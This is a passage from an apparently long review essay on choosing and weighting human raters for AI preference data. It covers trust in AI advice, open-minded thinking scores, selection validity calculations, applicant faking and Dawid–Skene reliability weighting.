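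Ability cannot explain much of the link between NFC and accuracy in this experiment, because no two of the traits Shaw and Nave measured had a correlation stronger than 0.19, positive or negative. But the problems came from a test on which people high in NFC tend to do slightly better, so their higher scores may partly reflect how well they could solve these problems on their own.

Need for closure, the preference for a definite answer, better predicted what people did after consulting the AI. People one standard deviation higher in need for closure had roughly twice the odds of adopting its answer. Across all three experiments, Shaw and Nave report that people with lower need for cognition, lower fluid intelligence and higher trust in AI surrendered more often.

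### Trust in AI

Trust also predicted reliance among experts, but NFC did not. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. The doctors rated 24 sets of skin lesion images, each from definitely benign to definitely malignant. They then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which five of its 24 ratings were wrong.

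The doctors rarely changed their minds. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer 10% of the time. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. Their NFC scores didn't predict either outcome or how much they trusted the AI. Doctors who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its corrections, but also more likely to give up a right answer because of it.

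The paper states that trust explained 24% of the variation in accepting corrections and 21% of the variation in keeping right answers. But its test statistics imply correlations of 0.24 and −0.21, which correspond to about 6% and 4% of the variation. Trust therefore predicted reliance on the AI only modestly.

This is weak evidence that NFC makes no difference. On average, each doctor had only two or three chances to defend a right answer against wrong advice, so the scores for individual doctors were very noisy. The AI also gave a number without reasons, so a doctor who enjoyed thinking had no argument to examine. Raters who read long explanations are more like the students in Jones and colleagues' conversations than like these doctors.

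Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task closer to commercial rating. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. At least a week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation.

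Workers with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its errors and were less accurate overall, even after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Beck and colleagues did not measure NFC, so their study cannot show whether NFC or attitude to AI better predicts who misses errors. Knowledge probably mattered as well. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the rules for reporting emissions.

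The advantage of sceptical workers also depended on how often the AI was wrong. They rejected more correct figures than other workers did, but this had little effect on their scores because four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. Suppose a sceptical worker catches 70% of errors and rejects 22% of correct figures, while a trusting worker catches 60% and rejects 14%. When four figures in seven are wrong, the sceptical worker makes the right decision 73% of the time and the trusting worker 71%. When one in ten is wrong, the sceptical worker is right 77% of the time and the trusting worker 83%.

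High trust in AI therefore looks more like a readiness to accept answers than a poor ability to tell true ones from false ones. It should matter little when raters compare two answers they know come from a language model, and more when they approve single answers, check an AI's labels or see an AI's opinion while they work. Very trusting raters might also check less carefully, which would make their comparisons noisier.

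Experience can change trust, so a single trust score may soon become outdated. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students who received feedback rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one. Yet 61% of those with the always-wrong advisor had accepted its final answer, so a rater can consider a model unreliable and still find its latest argument convincing.

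General political engagement seems to be a poor predictor of who is persuaded. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), American voters discussed a policy issue with a language model. Telling the model to argue for one side shifted their attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with conversations without that instruction. The shift was similar regardless of how much news people followed, their interest in politics or their familiarity with language models. People did move less when the model argued against their own party, but party loyalty can make people resist true arguments as well as false ones.

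### The missing evidence on open-minded thinking

None of the studies by Jones and colleagues, Carrillo and colleagues, Shaw and Nave, Küper and colleagues, and Beck and colleagues measured actively open-minded thinking (AOT), so they provide no direct evidence on whether AOT protects people from a persuasive wrong answer. The closest evidence is about weak arguments. Carrillo and colleagues cite *Susceptibility to poor arguments* for the findings that open-minded people are better at detecting fallacies and that people accept poor arguments more readily when they like the conclusion.

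Well-made arguments could produce a different result, because AOT includes a willingness to change one's mind. Ben, the invented rater high in AOT and low in NFC, might choose the three-year loan and then read the argument about inflation. He would take the argument seriously because it contradicts his opinion. He finds arithmetic a chore, so he might accept it without working out how much inflation would save. Ada, who never changes her opinions, would keep the right answer. But if both had started with the wrong answer, Ben would be more likely to accept a correction.

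A test of AOT should therefore count both how often raters correct wrong answers and how often they abandon right ones. Developers could have raters answer gold items, show them a well-argued case for the other option and let them answer again. Each rater's score would be the share of their wrong answers they corrected minus the share of their right answers they abandoned. A rater who corrects 70% of their wrong answers but abandons 50% of their right ones would score 20 points. One who corrects 40% and abandons 10% would score 30, despite changing their mind less often.

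## What selecting raters by these scores would gain

Suppose a developer gives every applicant the questionnaire for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and hires only the highest scorers. Personnel psychologists use a simple formula to estimate how much better the hired group will be than the applicants as a whole:

expected gain = r × mean standardised score of those selected

Here r is the validity coefficient, the correlation between the test score and the performance the developer wants to predict. A standardised score is a person's distance from the average applicant in standard deviations, and the gain in performance is also measured in standard deviations. If performance rises with the questionnaire score in a straight line, people who score one standard deviation above average should perform r standard deviations above average. A group with an average standardised score of 1.16 should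 therefore average 1.16 × r in performance.

### Hiring the top 30%

If scores follow a bell curve, the top 30% of applicants score 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on average. AOT correlated at 0.28 with truth sensitivity (d′) in Hubeny and colleagues' study of political headlines, so the expected gain in d′ from selecting these applicants is 0.28 × 1.16, or 0.32 standard deviations. In that study, d′ averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.49, so the selected raters would average 0.52 + 0.32 × 0.49, or 0.68.

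If half of the headlines are true and the rater has a neutral threshold (c = 0), the rater's accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Under these assumptions, accuracy rises from 60% to 63%.

The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.39, which would put the selected raters' accuracy between 62% and 64%. With the figures from the vaccine study (a correlation of 0.37, and a mean d′ of 1.21 with a standard deviation of 0.69), accuracy would rise from 73% to 77%. A stricter cut that kept only the top 10% would raise accuracy on political headlines a little more, to 65%, but the developer would need ten applicants for every hire.

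Selection improves accuracy by only three points, but judgments are so noisy that this raises the raters' margin over guessing from about 10 points to 13, a factor of 1.3. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, a developer would need about 1.3², or 1.7, times as many judgments from unselected raters to get the same improvement. That gain would make a two-minute questionnaire worthwhile if nothing else could achieve it with as little effort.

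### Three raters instead of one

An alternative is to ask three unselected raters to judge each headline and take the majority verdict. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 22% of headlines and exactly two on 43%, so the majority is right on 65%. That is better than one selected rater, but the developer has to pay for three judgments on every item, whereas it pays for the questionnaire only once per applicant. Combining the two methods by taking the majority verdict of three selected raters would raise accuracy to 69%.

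Persuasive wrong answers lead raters to make the same mistakes, which breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on half of the items and 30% of the time on the other half, where the wrong answer is persuasive. A single rater is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of three would be right on 97% of the easy items but 22% of the persuasive ones, for an average of 59%. Voting would not improve overall accuracy, and it would make the errors on persuasive items more consistent.

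In OpenAI's study *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), raters compared summaries of Reddit posts. A single rater agreed with the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed with it 77% of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent, the majority would have agreed with it about 81% of the time. The shortfall could be due to shared errors, a mixture of easy and hard pairs, or inconsistency among the researchers, who agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one set of comparisons.

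Selecting raters by AOT would not necessarily help with persuasive answers either, because raters who are more precise but no less biased can be wrong about them more consistently.

### How many gold items equal the questionnaire

A developer can also test applicants on the task itself, using gold items. The 80 political headlines in Hubeny and colleagues' data are in effect gold items, so we can compare the two methods directly by asking how many headlines a developer would need to learn as much about a rater's truth sensitivity as the AOT score reveals.

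The calculation uses the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of a test of k similar items:

reliability of k items = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The term ρ is the reliability of a single item. The d′ scores from all 80 headlines had a reliability of 0.68. Putting 80 and 0.68 into the formula and solving for ρ gives 0.026, so a single headline is a very poor test.

AOT correlates at 0.28 with measured d′, which contains noise. To estimate its correlation with a rater's true sensitivity, we divide by the square root of the reliability of d′: 0.28 / √0.68 = 0.34. The correlation between scores on a set of headlines and true sensitivity is the square root of the scores' reliability, so the set needs a reliability of 0.34², or about 0.115, to match the questionnaire. The formula gives that reliability at k = 4.9.

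About five headlines therefore provide as much information as the 13-item questionnaire. The same calculation for the vaccine data, where d′ had a reliability of 0.85, gives about three statements. The table shows what a developer could expect from hiring the top 30% of scorers on longer tests of political headlines.

| Screening test | Correlation with true d′ | Mean d′ of those hired | Accuracy |
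|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.52 | 60% |
| AOT questionnaire | 0.34 | 0.68 | 63% |
| 5 gold items | 0.34 | 0.68 | 63% |
| 20 gold items | 0.59 | 0.80 | 65% |
| 80 gold items | 0.82 | 0.91 | 67% |

These figures depend on the assumptions that any five headlines are as informative as any other five, that the answer key is right, and that applicants work as they would on the job. The gold items must also call for the same skill as the real task. They do here by construction, but they would not if a developer used headlines to choose raters of computer code. In practice nobody could calculate a useful d′ from five headlines, two or three of which might be true. A developer would do better to use pairs of headlines and count correct choices, which removes the acceptance threshold from the score.

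Gold items can also take much longer than questionnaire items. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task had three minutes for each question, so five questions would take 15 minutes. But applicants would be practising the job as they answered, and the test would catch Dan, the invented rater who would score well on both questionnaires without understanding interest.

### Three complications with validity coefficients

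Dividing by √0.68 above corrects for attenuation, the reduction in a correlation caused by measurement noise. Also correcting for noise in the AOT questionnaire, which had a reliability of 0.84 in this sample, would raise the estimate from 0.34 to 0.37. The higher figure is relevant to a theory about the trait, but a developer has to select raters with the noisy questionnaire. Selection researchers therefore often correct only for noise in the outcome, as *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* did in its review of medical school admissions.

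Noise in the outcome does not change the predicted gain. It lowers the correlation and increases the standard deviation of measured d′ by the same factor, so their product is the same whether both are corrected for noise or neither is. Multiplying the corrected correlation of 0.34 by the uncorrected standard deviation of 0.49 would overstate the gain by about a fifth.

Range restriction occurs when a sample covers only part of the range of scores. Suppose the developer hires the top 30% of applicants on AOT and later checks whether AOT predicts accuracy among the people hired. Their AOT scores would have about half the spread of all applicants' scores, so the correlation would be about 0.15, compared with 0.28 among all applicants. The developer might wrongly conclude that the questionnaire hardly works.

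Researchers can correct for this if they know how much less scores vary in the sample than in the group they want to describe. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out that the right comparison group is all job applicants, and that few studies report how widely applicants' scores varied. Hubeny and colleagues did not choose people by AOT, so there is no good reason to adjust their 0.28 upwards. A developer might need to adjust it downwards, because people who apply for rating work, or who have already passed another test, may be more alike than the study's participants.

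A test's incremental validity is how much it adds to the information a developer already has. Suppose a developer has given applicants 20 gold items, and AOT is related to their results only because both reflect true sensitivity. The best combination of the two scores would correlate with true sensitivity at 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the gold items alone. Accuracy among those hired would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. With 80 gold items, the AOT questionnaire would add almost nothing.

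AOT scores would add more to rater selection if they predicted something gold items don't measure, such as whether a rater still checks sources in the third week. They would add less if the developer also gave applicants the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), because a factor shared by AOT and the CRT accounted for most of what the two predicted in Hubeny and colleagues' data.

### What personnel research has found

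Employers have faced the choice between testing traits and testing the work itself for a century, and hundreds of studies have compared test scores with current or later job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, summarise and update their 2022 review of this research. The table sets some of their estimates beside those from an influential 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. Because validity varies between settings, the last column gives the figure it should exceed in about nine settings out of ten.

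| Predictor | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Openness questionnaire | – | 0.06 | −0.03 |

The estimates fell mainly because earlier reviewers had corrected too much for range restriction. They took the size of the correction from studies that tested applicants, among whom selection can narrow the range a lot, and applied it to all studies. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired on the basis of that test. For cognitive ability, a later analysis of 113 studies from this century lowered the estimate again, to 0.23.

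Sackett and colleagues conclude that job-specific tests tend to predict performance better than tests of general traits. They contrast samples, which show a person doing something like the work, with signs, which measure a trait that should help with it. Gold items are samples, and the AOT and need for cognition (NFC) questionnaires are signs. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on their paper, also emphasises matching what a test measures to the performance it should predict.

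Researchers still disagree about how far to correct the correlations. According to *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, Sackett and colleagues' approach suggests raising raw correlations by 0 to 30%, while critics favour anything from 30% to more than 70%. In that paper's example, a medical school makes 179 offers, and the test improves the expected make-up of the intake by 18 candidates without correction, 23 with a 30% correction and 30 with a 70% correction. *Interpreting validity evidence* objects to treating comparisons between predictors as a contest to find the single best one. That objection is fair for small differences in the table, such as the one between work samples and ability tests, but the gap between work samples and openness is much larger.

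The published correlations for personality questionnaires may also be too high. Kepes and McDaniel (2015), in *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, reanalysed the largest collection of studies on conscientiousness and put the overestimate at around 30%, mainly because small effects had gone unpublished. Hubeny and colleagues registered their plans in advance and reported all 15 traits, so their AOT figures are less open to this suspicion.

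The review does not cover AOT or NFC, and it applies only partly to rating. Most of the studies measured overall job performance, which can include teamwork and helping colleagues. Rating is narrower and depends more on reading and reasoning, so ability tests may predict how well people rate better than the table suggests. Sackett and colleagues add that ability has long been a very strong predictor of how well people learn in training, which would matter for raters who must learn long, changing instructions.

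Questionnaires about behaviour at work also did somewhat better than general ones. With items about work, conscientiousness had a validity of 0.25 and openness 0.12. A developer could try the same with AOT, for example by asking applicants how often they look for flaws in the answer they liked first. Nobody seems to have tested such a version on raters.

### How developers have chosen raters

The published accounts describe selecting raters by work samples. To build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI screened them. Applicants flagged sensitive content and ranked model outputs, and the researchers checked how often these judgements agreed with their own. Applicants also wrote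 replies to sensitive requests, and the researchers scored the replies from 1 to 7. Applicants were then asked for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but treated these as soft limits.

Stiennon and colleagues had used a similar process for the summaries. New raters completed a paid training round, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, about 10 to 20% of each rater's work came from a shared pool, so the researchers could keep comparing raters. They dismissed the lowest performers. Neither paper reports a questionnaire about thinking style.

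Both projects measured agreement with researchers, which is the same as accuracy only if the researchers are right. If the researchers overrate fluent answers, the screen will favour raters who do the same. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave Scale AI about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves, but warned that their task had no unambiguous right answer and that low agreement made quality control harder. Discussion can help researchers produce a better answer key. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed on about 65 to 80% of comparisons when they worked separately, depending on the difficulty, and on about 95% after discussing them. Some of that agreement may come from one researcher persuading another.

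Stiennon and colleagues also found that leaving out the judgments of raters who agreed less with the researchers did not improve the reward model, a result that should lower expectations of any kind of selection. Including judgments that raters had made with low confidence also worked better than omitting them. Removing judgments after collection shrinks the dataset as well as reducing noise, so the result does not show that choosing better raters in advance is useless. It does suggest that the remaining differences among raters who had already passed a screen were too small to justify losing data.

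Raters are still usually selected for agreement. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, lists two common criteria, agreement with other raters and agreement with experts. Less is known about how the largest developers select raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their choices, found no further information on the hiring of raters for GPT-4 and later work.

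Lambert describes current practice from the customer's side. Professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, usually through specialist vendors, and customers have to book people for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. A typical contract delivers weekly batches for about six weeks. The customer uses the first batches to refine the instructions and expects to throw away much of that data. Recruiting experts this way selects for job knowledge, which predicts performance well in personnel research. A credential is a rougher measure than a knowledge test, though, and customers who rely on a vendor may not know how it chose its people.

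### When the score decides who is hired

People in Hubeny and colleagues' studies had no reason to misrepresent how they think, since they received the same payment whatever their AOT score, but applicants for a rating job do have one. They could easily guess the desirable answer to "A person should always consider new information" or to an NFC item about enjoying complex problems. Sackett and colleagues mention incentives to fake as one way studies of applicants and studies of employees may differ.

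Faking could roughly halve the gain. Suppose a fifth of applicants give the best possible answer to every AOT item and are average in truth sensitivity. If the developer still hires the top 30%, two-thirds of the hires will be fakers. The rest will be the top eighth of the honest applicants, whose mean standardised score is 1.65. Averaged over everyone hired, the gain falls from 0.32 to 0.15 standard deviations, and accuracy falls from 63% to 62%. If fakers are worse raters than average, the gain could disappear.

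Faking might destroy less information than this if people who recognise the best answers are also better judges. But most applicants could probably recognise these answers, and would learn them quickly if people who had passed the test shared advice online.

Sackett and colleagues note that people can improve at work samples and knowledge tests through study and practice more readily than they can change their ability or personality. An applicant who practises finding errors in model answers may become better at the job, but learning what to tick on a questionnaire does not make anyone more open-minded. Work samples lose this advantage if applicants obtain the gold items, because they can then memorise the answers.

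Applicants can also ask a language model to fill in the test. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, gave models descriptions of invented and real people and had them answer as those people. The assigned levels of need for cognition explained 74 to 93% of the variation in the models' NFC scores, so a model can easily produce the profile of someone who enjoys thinking. The models were much worse at imitating people who reason badly. In all four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every simulated person got full marks on two reflection tests, including those described as unreflective. In three runs with other models, 49 to 85% of the simulated people got full marks, compared with fewer than 10% of the 473 human participants.

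Weatherhead and colleagues were studying simulation rather than cheating, but their results imply that unsupervised online versions of these tests are easy to pass with help. Some people use AI even when they have nothing to gain. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, an anonymous and unpaid study, Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026) dropped 17 of 900 records for outside AI assistance, and they may have missed other cases.

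Gold items have the same weakness if a language model can judge them correctly. They are more useful if the developer builds them from errors that strong models tend to miss, since an applicant who copies a model's verdict will fail them. Such items would also reveal raters who start copying after they are hired and so are paid human rates for AI judgments.

Another problem with reflection tests is that many people already know the answers. Weatherhead and colleagues asked Prolific participants which problems they had seen before, and between 41 and 75% said they had seen each item of the CRT-2, a four-item version that needs little arithmetic. One item asks how much dirt there is in a hole of a given size, and the answer is none. Hubeny and colleagues used the same four items. Even in a newly assembled test, between 5 and 32% of people had seen each item.

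Weatherhead and colleagues could adjust for this by estimating how people would have scored if every CRT-2 item had been new to them. A developer could not safely do the same when hiring, because applicants would have a reason to say they had never seen any of the items. Experienced online workers, who are often the best candidates for a rating job, are also the most likely to have seen these puzzles before.

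### The best case for trait scores

A defender of trait scores could accept all this and still argue that the scores are inexpensive, usable before any gold items exist, and most relevant where nobody knows the right answer.

A questionnaire is cheaper for screening a very large pool of applicants, because it needs no expert-written key and the developer can reuse it for every project. But most of the cost of a strict screen comes from attracting applicants who are then rejected, and that cost is the same for either kind of test. The developer also needs shared or gold items during the work to detect raters who have stopped paying attention. Once these exist, using five of them to screen applicants costs little more than the applicants' time.

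The argument about timing applies only for a short time, because a team can hardly tell raters what to look for until it has judged some examples itself. Stiennon and colleagues judged many summaries before they wrote the instructions for raters, and Ziegler and colleagues prepared their 100 examples before the main collection began. The questionnaire could still help a vendor that recruits people months before it knows which projects they will work on.

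The argument about unknown truth is more serious, because developers most need good judgment on questions they cannot check, and they have no gold items for these. A general trait such as AOT might predict accuracy there too. AOT correlated with truth sensitivity for both politics and vaccines, so the correlation is not limited to a single subject.

However, a developer who needs raters for a subject without known answers can also test applicants on a subject that has them and hope that the skill carries over. Scores on 20 gold items correlate at 0.59 with true sensitivity in the tested subject. Their correlation with sensitivity in the other subject would be 0.59 times the correlation between the two skills. If AOT predicts sensitivity in that other subject at 0.34, as it does for political headlines, the gold items predict it better whenever the two skills correlate at more than about 0.58.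 With 80 gold items, that threshold falls to 0.41.

The questionnaire could therefore identify good raters better than gold items do if the checkable subject is very different from the uncheckable one. Skill at spotting errors in arithmetic may have little to do with skill at judging a historical argument. We don't know how strongly rating skill in one subject correlates with rating skill in another, but developers could measure this by giving the same raters gold items in several subjects.

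How much AOT scores help also depends on why the truth is unknown. Some questions are too long or technical for ordinary raters to check, but a developer can pay specialists to establish a few answers and use those as gold items, though this is very expensive. Other questions divide people because of their values and convictions. Gold items are hardest to write for these questions, and AOT has not predicted who is impartial about them, so the trait helps least with them.

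If a developer used the questionnaire, it would be safest as a minor addition to a test of the work, with a low cut-off that excludes few people. Faking would then matter less, because applicants would gain little from faking their answers. The developer would also benefit little, and any cut-off would change whose judgments remain in the pool.

### Testing performance under AI advice

Mizrak and colleagues developed a test that falls between a general ability test and a set of gold items. It presents 24 decisions from working life, such as choosing a supplier or scheduling staff. For each decision, people read the evidence, make a first choice, see an AI's recommendation, judge it and then make a final choice. The recommendation is wrong in half of the scenarios. This resembles the rater's situation more closely than a list of headlines does, because people have evidence to weigh and see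 a confident answer on the screen.

The researchers gave the test to 780 employed adults in Türkiye. On average, people made the right final choice in 11.4 of the 24 scenarios, and the scores had a reliability of 0.88. By the Spearman–Brown formula, five such scenarios would have a reliability of about 0.60, compared with 0.12 for five political headlines. Each scenario took about 83 seconds, so five would take about seven minutes. High reliability shows only that people differ consistently on these scenarios, and part of that consistency could come from reading skill or effort.

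Mizrak and colleagues checked whether the test predicts anything else by comparing its scores with those from a separate set of six decisions. The two scores correlated at 0.41. The test explained a further 10% of the variation in decision quality after the researchers accounted for background, experience with AI, four conventional cognitive measures and three questionnaires on knowledge of AI, trust in it and confidence in using it. The three questionnaires had added only 0.3%. Trust in AI was unrelated to test scores, as we would expect when half of the advice is right, because trusting people's losses from bad recommendations cancel their gains from good ones.

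With a correlation of 0.41, the selection formula predicts a gain of 0.47 standard deviations from choosing the top 30%, well above the 0.32 for AOT. But the comparison favors the new test, because the two sets of decisions had a similar format and people made both in the same session, so anyone tired or hurried would have done badly on both. AOT scores were used to predict performance on a very different kind of task.

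The test did worse at identifying who resists a confident tone, which is the question of most interest for persuasive answers. When the AI's advice was wrong, people chose correctly 45% of the time if it sounded unsure and 40% if it sounded confident. The researchers expected a confident tone to have less effect on people with high overall scores, but found no sign of this. The difference between the two tones may also come from the scenarios themselves, because the researchers attached each tone to particular scenarios rather than varying it at random.

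Mizrak and colleagues advise against using the test on its own for hiring. The test needs studies in other countries, repeat testing and evidence that it predicts later work. Scores may also mean slightly different things in different occupations. Candidates could also look up the answers, because the paper's appendix contains all 24 scenarios and the scoring key.

A developer could borrow the format and write private scenarios from its own model's right and wrong answers. New raters could take this test and the AOT and NFC questionnaires in their first week, after the developer had hired them and told them the scores would not affect their pay. A few months later, the developer could compare all three scores with the raters' accuracy on gold items hidden in their ordinary work. Hidden items measure how people rate when they don't know anyone is checking, which a screening test cannot do.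 Carla, for example, has the ability but usually wants to get through the batch, so she might pass any test in her first week.

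## Weighting raters' judgments

A developer who keeps every rater can still give some raters' judgments more weight than others'. The weights could come from gold items, trait scores or the ratings themselves. The ratings are the cheapest source because the developer has already paid for them, but a method that relies on them alone can only compare raters with one another.

### The Dawid–Skene method

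Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Guess the correct label for each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rate by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
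4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 3 gives each label a probability, so a doubtful item counts only partly for or against a rater in the next round. If raters err independently and both labels are equally common, a rater who is right with probability p should get a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of being right. A rater who guesses gets a weight of 0, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) derives this kind of weighted vote by taking the logarithm of the Dawid–Skene formula.

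Suppose Hana, Ivan and Jo judge the same 100 pairs of answers. All three agree on 44 pairs. Hana disagrees with the other two on 12, Ivan on 14 and Jo on 30. The table shows how their estimated accuracies change.

| Estimate | Hana | Ivan | Jo | Chance that the majority is right when Hana disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, from the majority vote | 88% | 86% | 70% | 66% |
| Second | 86% | 84% | 63% | 58% |
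| Final | 90% | 80% | 60% | 40% |

By the end, Hana's weight is 2.20 and the other two weights add up to 1.79, so her vote decides the 12 pairs on which she disagrees with the other two raters.

The method can estimate the raters' accuracies without an answer key by using how often they agree. Hana and Ivan agree on 74 pairs, while Jo agrees with Hana on only 58 and with Ivan on 56. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so independent raters with accuracies of 90% and 80% should agree 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The final accuracies in the table reproduce all three agreement rates. The only other set that does so swaps each rater's accuracy and error rate, which would make all three raters wrong more often than right.

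The full version estimates a separate error rate for each true label, so it can also correct for a rater like Grace, who approves too many wrong answers. Estimating these extra rates requires more data, and according to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), the full version often overfits small datasets.

In simulations with three, five or seven raters per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points when none of the simulated raters was adversarial. A simpler rule, which weighted raters by how often they agreed with the consensus, did no better than a majority vote with three raters, probably because each rater's own vote made up a third of that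 consensus. The simulated raters erred independently, which suits Dawid–Skene. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that, with real people, even sophisticated weighting has trouble consistently beating a simple majority.

### Estimating precision in reward learning

Reward learning can use the same alternation to estimate each rater's precision, β. The developer first fits the rewards as if all raters were equally precise, then finds the β that best explains each rater's choices, refits the rewards with those values, and repeats. The developer also has to fix the average β, because doubling every β and halving every reward would predict the same choices. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a related quantity, the probability that a rater's label is correct. After each round, it sets this probability to the model's average confidence in that rater's labels.

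Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid–Skene to two public datasets in which several people had rated each pair of answers for helpfulness. They dropped pairs that the method classified as ties and gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. In MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, the share of ties rose from 12% with equal weights to 29% with Dawid–Skene, which means that many apparent preferences had rested on weak evidence.

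The trained models improved in most comparisons, but usually by only a few points. With direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, a Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on difficult requests rose from 43.7% with ordinary training to 46.6%. A Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. When Huang and colleagues left out the Dawid–Skene step, the Llama model's win rate was 42.5%, slightly worse than with ordinary training. AI judges decided which responses won, so the results don't show that the models became more truthful.

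The second dataset did not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater. The reliability scores for that dataset may therefore not correspond to particular people. In MultiPref, the lowest scores mostly went to people who had rated very few pairs, which gave the method too little data. A trait score might help with these raters.

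### Where a trait could enter

A model of rater precision could include a trait as follows:

log βᵢ = a + b·traitᵢ + uᵢ

Here, a sets the typical precision, and b is the change in log precision for each standard deviation of the trait. If b were 0.2, a rater one standard deviation above average would have a β about 22% higher than the typical rater's. The last term, uᵢ, covers everything else that makes rater i more or less precise.

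The first two terms supply a prior, which is an estimate of the rater's precision before they have rated anything. As ratings come in, the developer can combine the prior with the rater's own record:

estimate = ω × own record + (1 − ω) × prior, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of uᵢ among raters, and V is the variance due to noise in the rater's own record. V shrinks as the record grows, so ω approaches 1 and the trait loses its influence. The reason is clear from the form of the Dawid–Skene estimate in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021), where the prior is a single factor, multiplied by another for every item the rater has labelled.

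The headline data from Hubeny and colleagues give an idea of how fast a prior based on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) would fade, if truth sensitivity (d′) stands in for log β. The prior would still have 68% of the weight after 20 headlines with known answers, 30% after 100, and 4% after 1,000. It would fade more slowly if the developer had to infer the answers, because the developer would learn less about the rater from each rating.

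*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used the same formula, without any traits, to correct for differences in how people use a 0–100 scale. The data came from 1,394 people in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings from 75 countries. Fitting each person separately reduced the error in predicting their scores by 7.0%, and pulling each person's estimate towards the average reduced it by 8.6%. The correction does not change the order of any two answers for a given person, so it could not improve predictions of which answer they would prefer.

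Even a prior given its full weight would change few verdicts. Suppose a panel has one rater from the top 30% on AOT and two average raters. Their expected accuracies on political headlines are 63% and 60%, which give weights of about 0.55 and 0.42 when calculated from the unrounded accuracies. If the two average raters agree, their combined weight of 0.83 outvotes the high scorer. If they disagree, the high scorer's vote decides. In both cases, the verdict is the same as in an unweighted majority vote. The high scorer would need an accuracy of about 70% to outvote the other two.

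In a very large panel of independent raters, ideal weights based on AOT would help as much as collecting about 7% more ratings, while weights based on each rater's true sensitivity would help as much as collecting about 60% more. The gain is roughly the square of the ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. Most of the benefit therefore has to come from using the raters' own records.

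No published reward model seems to use AOT or need for cognition (NFC) in this way. In the closest precedent, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) modelled precision in PRISM from age, education, familiarity with language models and other personal details. They estimated higher precision for people aged 55 to 64 and for people somewhat familiar with language models, each relative to a reference group. Fluency in English made almost no difference.

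Their model has no uᵢ, so two people with the same profile get the same precision however differently they rate. It also treats all 42,306 comparisons as independent, although they came from about 1,500 people, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are. In this model, a rater is precise if their choices fit the shared reward, so older raters might seem more precise simply because their tastes are more typical. In the same dataset, Raj found that six personal characteristics explained almost none of the differences in how people used the scale. Gender explained the most, at 1.8%.

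### Human attributes in feedback to robots

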